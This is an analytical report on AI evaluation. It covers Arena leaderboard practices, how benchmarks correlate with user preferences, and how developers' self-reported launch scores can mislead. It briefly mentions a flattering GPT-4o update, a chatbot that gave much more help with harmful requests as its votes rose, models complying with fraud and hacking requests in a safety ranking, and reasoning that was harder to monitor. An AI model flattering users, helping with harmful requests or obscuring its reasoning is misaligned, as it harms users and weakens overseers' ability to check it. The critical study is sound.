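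Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, and they can withdraw an unreleased model or keep its result private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Instead, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it has collected "enough" new votes after release. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to require 2,000 votes.

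New votes are an effective way to correct for luck. If the 15-point boost in the earlier example came from 1,200 votes, adding 2,000 new ones would reduce it to about 6 points, and a rating based only on the new votes would have no such boost. But new votes don't remove the advantage developers get from trying many variants and choosing the one voters like most. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

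Other changes affect how far outsiders can check the results. In mid-2025, LMArena said it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard. Arena's current rules say only that it releases "a fraction of the data collected", which may or may not include every vote. The 30 April version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed a developer to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, but the current version no longer mentions this. The system prompt matters to buyers because a model may write quite differently when they use it themselves with different instructions.

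### Do voters agree with each other?

Even a perfectly run vote can hide disagreement. Suppose 60% of voters prefer model A in four battles out of five, and the other 40% prefer model B just as strongly. A wins 56% of the votes and leads by about 42 rating points. A looks slightly better, although every voter has a strong preference for one model. If the two groups' shares were reversed, B would lead by the same amount. The ranking therefore depends on who visits the site, and Arena's visitors are volunteers, not a representative sample of the people who use AI at work.

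Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure this disagreement. They used a public set of early Arena votes on about 20 models and selected the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had taken part in at least 25 battles. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and compared each ranking with the overall one.

| How the users' rankings were calculated | Average correlation with the overall ranking |
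|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.04 |
| Elo | 0.43 |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. That conclusion depends on how much of the disagreement between users is real rather than noise. Users asked an average of 59 different questions each. Each battle compared two of the 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times per user. A rating based on six votes has a standard error of about 140 points.

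Even if all the users had exactly the same taste, this noise would make their rankings differ. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, the expected correlation with the overall ranking would be about 0.57 for a user with 59 votes and 0.41 for one with 25. The observed Elo figure of 0.43 is within that range. If the standard deviation were 150 points, the expected correlations would be 0.72 and 0.56, and differences in taste would have to explain more of the gap. Gârbacea and colleagues test whether the average correlations differ from zero but don't compare them with what users with identical tastes would produce.

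The Bradley-Terry result is harder to believe, because both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual preferences towards the overall ranking. But each user's Elo ratings start equal for all models and change only with that user's votes, so other people's choices don't affect them. Random noise could weaken a correlation, but it is very unlikely to create an average correlation of 0.43 across 115 people. These users' votes therefore seem to agree substantially with the overall ranking, and the Bradley-Terry calculation failed to detect that agreement.

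One likely reason is that Bradley-Terry estimates are unstable with so few votes. If a model has won its only two battles, it has no losses to limit its best-fitting rating, which is infinitely high. Elo moves a rating by at most 32 points per vote, so two lucky wins can't put a model far ahead. The instability isn't a problem for Arena's main leaderboard, where each model has at least a thousand votes.

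Some evidence suggests that users really do differ in how they rate models. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's ratings from the subjects they asked about and the style they wrote in. Compared with assuming that everyone agreed with the average, the predictions had a 35% smaller error for Elo ratings and a 12% smaller error for Bradley-Terry ratings. But the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 users, and they had used the same 18 to choose the prediction program's design, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

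A stronger test would split each user's votes in half. If the first half predicted the second better than the overall ranking did, that would be good evidence of personal taste, but the test would need users with far more votes than most of these had. Until someone runs it, it is reasonable to use the overall ranking to find a few strong candidates and then compare them on one's own tasks, since a person's needs may differ from the average even if much of the measured disagreement is noise.

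### What Arena sells and measures now

Arena has become a large business. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October it raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its income comes from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. By June 2026, sales had reached a rate of $100 million a year, although customers pay for what they use and have not committed to that amount.

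Some of the companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely quote their rankings when they launch models, so a high ranking is valuable to them. Arena has a financial reason to keep large developers satisfied, though this doesn't show that payments affect the rankings. Yupp, its only direct competitor, closed in March 2026, so there is no longer a similar service to compare it with.

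Arena now has rankings for coding, images and agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools. Votes in these rankings are harder to interpret than votes on chat. A visitor can quickly see whether a program runs and looks right, but can't easily tell whether another programmer could maintain it. When maintainers in METR's study rejected working code, a common reason was that it would be hard to maintain. An agent may also do something harmful along the way and still deliver a good result.

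Arena has stopped relying on votes for some questions. On 3 December 2026 it published its first safety ranking for agents, described in the Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Arena selected 735 dangerous requests, such as help with fraud or hacking, from 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to 15 models with downloadable weights, in an environment without internet access. Other models judged whether the tested models had helped.

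On average, the models went along with the request in about 15% of attempts, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Over five attempts, 28.8% of requests succeeded at least once. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after using a tool, which a person who read only the final answer would have missed.

This ranking is a benchmark, although its tasks come from real users. User votes would measure the same thing poorly, because someone who asks for help with a fraud is likely to prefer the model that helps.

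## How well do benchmark scores predict what users prefer?

Arena needs at least 1,000 votes to rate a model, while a benchmark can score one without asking any users. If benchmark scores put models in the same order as votes, they could be used instead of votes. Researchers test this by scoring a group of models on benchmarks, asking people to compare or rate the same models' answers, and calculating how closely the two sets of results agree.

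### What a rank correlation shows

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The most common version, Spearman's, starts from the difference d between each model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Here is an invented example with five:

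| Model | Benchmark rank | Users' rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That is a high correlation, but there are only 120 ways to order five models, and 8 of them match the benchmark at least this well. A benchmark unrelated to users' preferences would therefore reach 0.8 or higher about one time in 15. A single model can also change ρ a lot. If users agreed with the benchmark about the order of B, C, D and E but put A fourth instead of first, ρ would be 0.4.

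With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is statistically significant at the 5% level. With ten, ρ has to be above about 0.65 or below about −0.65. Collecting more votes makes each model's position more certain but doesn't change these thresholds, which depend on the number of models.

Some studies use Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the scores themselves come to a straight line, but it has the same weakness. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found very high correlations between benchmarks on unrelated subjects when only five leading models had taken both. The paper attributes these correlations to the choice of models, because the strongest model overall tends to come top on both tests. Searching many benchmarks for the best match adds to the problem. Among 130 benchmarks unrelated to users' ratings, one or two would probably show a correlation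 of 0.95 or stronger, positive or negative, across five models. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) warn in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that researchers have no standard procedure for testing whether benchmarks agree, which can lead to invalid conclusions.

### Ten chatbots with the same starting point

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models six days each to train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. The researchers ran the ten chatbots on 20 benchmarks, and visitors at a conference and online compared the chatbots' answers blind. The chatbots were all the same size, so size can't explain why some did better than others on both measures.

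To summarise the benchmarks, Huang and colleagues calculated how far each chatbot had moved from the base model's score towards that of NVIDIA's own finished chatbot, and took the median over 12 tests. This measure of progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. Individual tests varied widely:

| Benchmark | Task | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat requests, marked by a model judge | 0.95 |
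| Arena-Hard | Chat requests, marked by a model judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | −0.30 |

The long-context tests, which require a model to use information from very long texts, also had negative correlations. Neither mathematics result is distinguishable from zero, so the negative sign for HMMT means little. The human ratings were also imprecise. Each had a standard error of roughly 30 points because they came from 795 votes on eleven models, and the chatbots in second to seventh place were within 57 points of each other. Such errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true correlation between overall progress and preference may be higher than 0.73.

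The chatbot with the best AIME score, trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, came eighth out of ten in the user vote. It had learned to reason at length before answering. The benchmark runs allowed it up to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), but the voting site allowed only 2,048. In 8.6% of its answers on the site, it used up the limit while reasoning, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Part of the disagreement between the benchmark and the voters therefore came from the difference in token limits, although users who want a quick reply have good reason to dislike a model that thinks for too long.

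Length also helped other chatbots win votes. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and a chatbot's median answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with its rating, slightly higher than the correlation for benchmark progress. WildBench's correlation of 0.95 may partly reflect a preference for detailed answers shared by its model judge and voters. But length doesn't fully explain the link between benchmarks and ratings, because benchmark progress still had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings after adjusting for length and formatting.

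In a second stage, each AI model received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The correlation between benchmark progress and the adjusted ratings fell to 0.30. With only ten chatbots, a fall of this size could be due to chance, but the changes in individual chatbots show how ratings can rise while benchmark progress barely changes or falls. The median answer from DeepSeek's chatbot grew from 61 tokens to 508. The chatbot gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's, but only 4 points of benchmark progress. MiniMax's chatbot gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs required.

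Across all ten chatbots, the correlation between the change in progress and the change in rating was −0.19. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate positive link, but the result gives no reason to assume that people will like a model more after an update raises its scores.

### Which tests come closest to users' preferences?

Tests of broad knowledge often predict users' preferences well. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) had people compare twelve models' answers to 57 open questions in Estonian without seeing the models' names. They then compared the models' win rates with their scores on seven tests. The Pearson correlation was 0.86 for multiple-choice questions from Estonian school exams and 0.80 for finding the word that fits a definition. It was only 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news, which was scored by ROUGE-L,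 a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

The low figure for summaries shows that ROUGE scores on summaries were a poor guide to which model people preferred for other questions. Readers never saw the summaries, so the figure doesn't show that they disagreed with ROUGE about them. Even the 0.44 correlation depends heavily on Mistral Nemo, which did badly on both measures. The published figures for the other eleven models give a correlation of about 0.1.

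The study with the most annotators gives weaker evidence than its size suggests. For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) paid 2,104 people to compare Llama 2 chat models with GPT-3.5 on more than 13,000 single requests and longer conversations, with at least three people judging each comparison. Most of the 160 benchmarks correlated strongly with these judgements. The exceptions included judgements of help with language and open question answering, which had little relation to most benchmarks. On safety and on requests designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse with the annotators.

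However, there were only four Llama models, and they differed mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Any two measures that improve with size will correlate across these models. There are only 24 ways to order four models, so on average six or seven of 160 unrelated benchmarks would match a given human ranking perfectly by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human scores. They fitted a formula to three of the models, using about 150 benchmark scores for each, and used it to predict the fourth model's scores. The predictions were generally close, but the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from them. When the model being predicted was one of the two middle sizes, the formula only had to find a value between those of the smaller and larger models in the same family. The result doesn't show that the formula would work for a model from another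 developer.

Benchmark scores and user preferences agree much less on coding. For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that offers programmers two suggestions while they work and counts the one they accept as a vote. It collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people on ten models. The resulting ranking had correlations of 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10 with three standard benchmarks, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding votes. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to more realistic tasks. Most of the programmers' requests involved filling a gap in existing code, while coding benchmarks often use self-contained problems like those in interviews or competitions.

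These votes are a limited measure of code quality, though. The median programmer voted seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, long enough to see whether a few lines fit but not to discover a bug that shows up later. Five of the ten models were also about equally strong, so their ranking was partly due to chance.

Model judges can come close to human rankings, as WildBench did. In the Estonian study, a ranking by Claude 3.7 Sonnet correlated at 0.94 with the human one. But *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found much weaker agreement when it compared judges' rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Each ranking came from comparing every model with one fixed opponent. The average Kendall's τ was 0.48, which means the judge and the voters agreed on about three in four pairs of models. Kendall's τ is usually lower than Spearman's ρ for the same rankings, but this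 result would still correspond to a ρ of only about 0.67.

Benchmark scores are more likely to match people's preferences when people judge the same fault that the benchmark measures. *PersistBench* (2026) tests how chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, for example by agreeing with the user too readily. Six annotators compared eight models on these faults, and the models they preferred had lower failure rates on the automatic test. The 150 ratings support the broad order of the models but are too few to show how large the gaps between them are.

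A high correlation between a broad benchmark average and user ratings can hide large differences between tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports that the average scores of 13 models correlated at about 0.86 with their Arena ratings, but that a small group of tasks produced most of this agreement. Scores on one of these tasks, a question-answering test called HotpotQA, correlated at 0.97 on their own. Two models with similar Arena ratings can therefore have quite different strengths.

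### Does the link weaken among models that score alike?

There is a statistical reason to expect this. Suppose a benchmark and a set of votes both measure the same quality, each with its own random error. If V is the variance in quality among the models and E is the variance of the error in each measure, the expected correlation is

V / (V + E)

If model quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors in each measure have a standard deviation of 5, the correlation is 100 / 125 = 0.8. Among a few leading models whose quality has a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to 9 / 34, or about 0.26. It falls because the models differ less in quality, even though both measures are as accurate as before.

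The Estonian results fit this pattern. The three smallest models scored 54 to 57% on the exams and came last with users, while the other nine scored 74 to 91%. Among those nine, the correlation between exam scores and win rates is about 0.54, based on the published figures, compared with 0.86 for all twelve. Much of the original agreement therefore came from the gap between the three smallest models and the rest, which most buyers would expect without a study.

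Users can also clearly notice differences between models with similar scores. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had 776 people each talk to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni both averaged 0.575 on 40 audio tasks, but users rated their satisfaction with them at 4.98 and 4.21 out of 6, respectively, a gap of more than four standard errors.

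*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that shortened benchmarks agree with the full versions less often when the models being compared are close in performance. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so the strength of the link between benchmark scores and user preferences among those models is unknown. But a one-point lead on a benchmark is weak evidence that users will prefer the leader, even if the benchmark correlates strongly with preferences across a wide range of models.

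### Can reweighting a benchmark improve its predictions?

Benchmarks normally count every question equally, although some questions may predict users' preferences better than others. Suppose model A answers only the first of three questions correctly, and model B answers only the other two correctly, so B wins by two points to one. If users prefer A, and in many similar comparisons the model they prefer is also the one that answers the first question correctly, an evaluator could make that question worth three points and leave the others at one. A would then win by three points to two.

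Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, automated this. They used more than 4,000 models' answers to about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks. A model's score s is the weighted sum of its results. For each pair in which model i is preferred to model j, the program calculates a penalty of

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

The penalty is large when the preferred model has the lower score, and close to zero when its score is much higher. The program adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty.

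The preferences did not come directly from people. They came from reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people or another AI model would prefer. In the hardest test, the researchers learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and applied them to larger ones. The table shows how many pairs of these unseen models each method put in the right order:

| Source of preferences | All questions equal | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
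|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, helpfulness | 54% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT2, helpfulness | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| ArmoRM, honesty | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| DPA, honesty | 57% | 68% | 75% |

Reweighting raised the rank correlation from 0.15 to 0.71 for ArmoRM's helpfulness preferences, but only from 0.04 to 0.33 for GPT2's. Much of the gain came from finding relevant material, since choosing the single best of 52 tasks brought more than half of the improvement in every case. With GPT2, reweighting ranked no more pairs correctly than the best single task did.

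The method also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. As few as 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found the best groups of 20 by testing how well each one worked, which an evaluator couldn't do in advance. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge the more basic difficulty that an evaluator who already has a reliable ranking of users' preferences may not need a new benchmark. The best answer is that the evaluator could use the weights on models nobody has rated yet, so the results on unseen models matter most.

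Gan and colleagues used human ratings, but had only seven rated models. Their full collection of about 16,000 audio test items had a correlation of 0.85 with users' satisfaction. They tried to improve on this with ridge regression, which finds a weight w for each item by minimising

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + α × sum of w²

With thousands of items and only a few models, countless sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly. The second term favours small weights, and α controls how strongly. Predictions based on 100 carefully chosen items had a correlation of 0.978 with users' ratings. But in each round the researchers trained the regression on six models and calculated the correlation over all seven, so most of the ratings used to test it had also been used to train it.

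In a fairer test, they trained the regression on five models and used it to predict which of the other two models users preferred, repeating this for all 21 possible pairs. With the 100 chosen items, reweighting raised the share of correct predictions from 83% to 88%. With the full benchmark, it raised the number of correct predictions from 17 to 18 out of 21. The gain on unseen models was about one extra pair, which is far less impressive than the rise from 0.85 to 0.978. With 100 items picked at random, reweighting lowered the share of correct predictions from 83% to 76%.

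### Should a benchmark predict preferences at all?

A benchmark that predicted users' preferences perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. It would have given a high score to the flattering GPT-4o update, which users in OpenAI's A/B test liked. In RSI Arena's second stage, MiniMax's chatbot became more popular while also giving much more help with harmful requests. Its score on StrongREJECT, a safety test where lower scores are safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. A developer who had replaced StrongREJECT with a better predictor of votes would have seen the chatbot improve and missed the increase in harmful help.

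When a benchmark and users rank models differently, the benchmark may be measuring correctness that users can't see. *LiveBench* (2024) marks answers against a key, so an attractive style can't raise a model's score. Its scores broadly correlate with Chatbot Arena's, but some models do noticeably better on one than on the other. A model that does better on LiveBench may be right more often than voters realise, or its correct answers may be hard to read, and the correlation can't show which.

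The voice assistants show that benchmark scores and user ratings can both miss something important. In conversations that involved tasks such as booking a flight, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed 56% of the required steps and Qwen3-Omni completed 37%. Users were no more satisfied with GPT-4o-mini-audio, which they rated 3.5 out of 6, than with Qwen3-Omni, which they rated 3.7, and the difference could be due to chance. Dissatisfied users of GPT-4o-mini-audio often complained that its voice was inconsistent, which a count of completed steps would not detect. But the satisfaction ratings did not reflect its higher completion rate, which still matters to a buyer who needs the flight booked.

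A test may also disagree with users because it measures something they don't need. When MiniMax's chatbot lost marks for leaving out a required final line, that mattered to users whose software reads the line, but not to people who only read the answer. Users in different cultures may also want different knowledge. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite research by Son and colleagues in which a test built for Korean had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, compared with 0.86 for a translation of MMLU. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose preferences a benchmark should predict. *SlopBench* (2026), which introduces a test of repetitive AI writing, also warns that human rankings depend on who votes.

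To investigate why users disagree with a benchmark, an evaluator could ask them to choose between two answers, then show them the correct solution, the source document or the results of running the code, and ask them to choose again. If their choices move towards the benchmark's ranking, the benchmark was measuring something they wanted but couldn't see. If they still prefer the lower-scoring model, their reasons may reveal a quality that the benchmark leaves out.

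## What is lost when developers report their own results?

Most people first see a new model's scores in its developer's launch announcement. These scores are self-reported, meaning that the developer produced and published them. The developer chooses the harness, the limit on thinking time, the number of attempts, the prompt and the version of the model. It also decides how to run rival models and which results to show. Each choice can change a score, or the impression it gives, even if the developer says nothing false.

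*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI explains many of these choices in its footnotes. A developer that discloses less may have made the same ones.

### Why does one model have two scores on ARC-AGI-3?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. The model receives a grid of colours and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. The model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time, and 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

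In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, explains a similar gap for the earlier GPT-6 Astra more fully in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

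| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapted harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the adapted harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

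According to ARC Prize, the standard score shows how models compare when they all have the same minimal interface, while the adapted score shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argues for the adapted score. ChatGPT and Codex keep the model's reasoning and summarise long histories, so a test without these features makes the model work in a way its users never see. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out each game again after every move.

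This is a good argument if the buyer will use those products or the same settings. But the adapted harness no longer separates the leading models. The table combines Faisal's figures for the standard harness with the higher scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*. For Claude and Gemini, those higher scores presumably come from their own developers' adapters.

| Model | Standard harness | Higher listed score |
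|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's model leads in one column and Anthropic's in the other. The standard harness shows much larger differences, although some of them may reflect how well each model performs after losing its reasoning. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard approach as the fair way to compare providers. That approach tests every model under the same conditions, but these may suit some models better than others.

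OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra mixed results from the two harnesses. It put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. A footnote explained how OpenAI had run Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison with Sol as 62.7% against 7.8%, and notes that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the mixed comparison. The improvement is still very large, at 55 points instead of 92. But only weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued that the standard harness understated Sol's ability. In OpenAI's own test on the public games, the two settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

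The comparison with Claude has the same problem. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with the Strands harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports 99% for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using a harness that has models write out each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. Both results come from the harnesses' own makers, and Zeng and colleagues used only the public games. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a gap of 99.9% to 30.2% shows much about which model is better at the games.

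### How do limits, attempts and prompts change a score?

OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. For Astra's adapted runs on ARC-AGI-3, the table lists 99.9%, although Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort. That difference is only 1.3 points, but with the standard harness Astra's scores varied by 45 points between effort levels. A user on a cheaper setting may therefore get much worse results than the published score suggests.

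Limits on time or length can affect one model more than another. OpenAI built a test from 20 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, but OpenAI says a 300-turn limit held Sol back. At similar settings, Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Using that figure, Astra's score is a little over three times Sol's, instead of about seven times. On another hacking test, ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its own two models to measure their full ability, and says this made little difference because they work quickly.

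Allowing a model more attempts also raises its score. On SRE-Bench, where a model must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI put the single-attempt figure in its table and mentioned the four-attempt figure in the text. A developer could advertise only the higher figure without saying anything false.

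Rerunning only the failures has a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. If a model passes a game half the time, a second attempt raises its probability of passing to 75%. Zeng and colleagues disclosed this rule, but a reader who sees only "99%" would probably assume that one model attempted each game once.

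The prompt can also contain advice about what the graders want. For the coding benchmark FrontierCode, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". The footnote about this message applies only to Astra's scores. OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test and that Codex gives the model similar instructions, so Codex users should get much of the same benefit, though people who use the model through another program might not. Astra scored 53.3% on the main version of the test, compared with 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Claude Opus 5, so even a slightly better prompt could change their order.

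### Is the tested model the one people can use?

A developer may test a version that differs from the product, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Arena. OpenAI warns that its test results may differ slightly from those of ChatGPT, which uses other system prompts and tools. The differences are much larger for hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards, and the released version refuses to write such attacks. Removing the safeguards makes sense for finding out how dangerous a model could be, but the score does not measure what an ordinary customer can do with it.

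An earlier case involved FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard, original mathematics problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored just over 25%, when the best published results were about 2%. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation, which some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI kept some back. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

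When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's own result. OpenAI's test had used 180 problems and Epoch AI's had used 290, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points and the gap is very unlikely to be chance. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize confirmed that the released model was different from the one it had tested in December.

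All these explanations may be partly right. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score, from a run with less computing power, that was close to Epoch AI's result, so the December announcement was not necessarily false. But people who bought access to o3 in April had read about a higher score than the model they were using reached in an outside test.

### How do developers run their rivals?

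A launch table usually includes competitors, and someone has to decide how to test them. OpenAI's footnotes for the GPT-6 Astra launch describe several decisions about Anthropic's models:

| Test | What OpenAI did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | Ran the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and had Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused | An OpenAI model marked the answers, and Fable's score partly reflects another model |
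| ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro | Used scores from Claude Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards | A Fable user may get worse results |
| Three biology and chemistry tests | Left out Fable 5 and 5.1 because they refused most questions | A reader who skips the footnotes sees only a dash |
| BenchCAD | Used Claude scores from a version of the test with three changes | The companies' models did not take exactly the same test |

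These decisions don't all favour OpenAI. Using Mythos probably raised the figures for Fable, and counting refusals as wrong answers would have made Fable look far worse on biology. There is often no neutral option, because a researcher whose work involves biology needs to know that a model will refuse most questions, while someone interested in the model's scientific knowledge would want to leave the refusals out.

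In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the company noted that Fable's results exclude nine tasks in which a fallback model was used. Including those tasks could raise or lower Fable's score, depending on how an evaluator counts them.

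### Which results do readers see?

OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes 17 tests with scores for both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, its strongest rival at the time. Astra did better on 15 of them. One exception was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, where Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. A reader who counted wins would conclude that Astra was better, even though Fable 5.1 led on this independent index. The index depends on its own choice of tests and weights, so it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 was better. But OpenAI chose most of the other tests, and several were its own.

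Missing results are harder to notice. OpenAI's table listed 67.0 for Astra on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index and a dash for Fable 5.1, which TNW reports led the index with 70. That score may not have been available when OpenAI prepared the table. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI also gave no result for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work. Such an omission can mean that the model did badly, that the test had become too easy or that nobody had run it, and readers can't tell which.

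Companies publish some unfavourable results about their own models. OpenAI's table for GPT-6.2 Astra shows it losing to all three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The same page reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Selective reporting is therefore mostly a matter of which results companies emphasise. In November, OpenAI presented Astra as the best model for scientists, based on two science tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) confirms that Astra led one of them, Terminal-Bench-Science, but ranks it second to Claude Fable 5.2 in physics reasoning, factual knowledge and the overall index.

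Published scores can also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra launch page and found that OpenAI had altered five figures. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that scores on most tests vary by a few points, depending on the version, the harness and the run.

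That explanation is plausible for FrontierMath. The scores in OpenAI's table fit a test of 41 problems. On a test that small, the drop from 87.8% to 78% would be a difference of only four problems, and the margin of error is about 11 points either way. But if several runs give different results, choosing which one to publish gives the developer the same advantage as picking the best of many variants on Arena. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted in TNW, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered the more innocent explanation that the model, harness and grading often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. The edits are compatible with both explanations, and only OpenAI has the records of its runs.

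### What can't outsiders check about an internal test?

Some of the tests in launch announcements exist only inside the company. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra includes at least four internal tests of work skills:

| Internal test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 50.0% | 47.4% | 35.8% |
| Data science | 40.9% | 30.5% | 34.7% |
| Database migration | 63.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% |
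| Medicinal chemistry | 49.3% | 47.4% | – |

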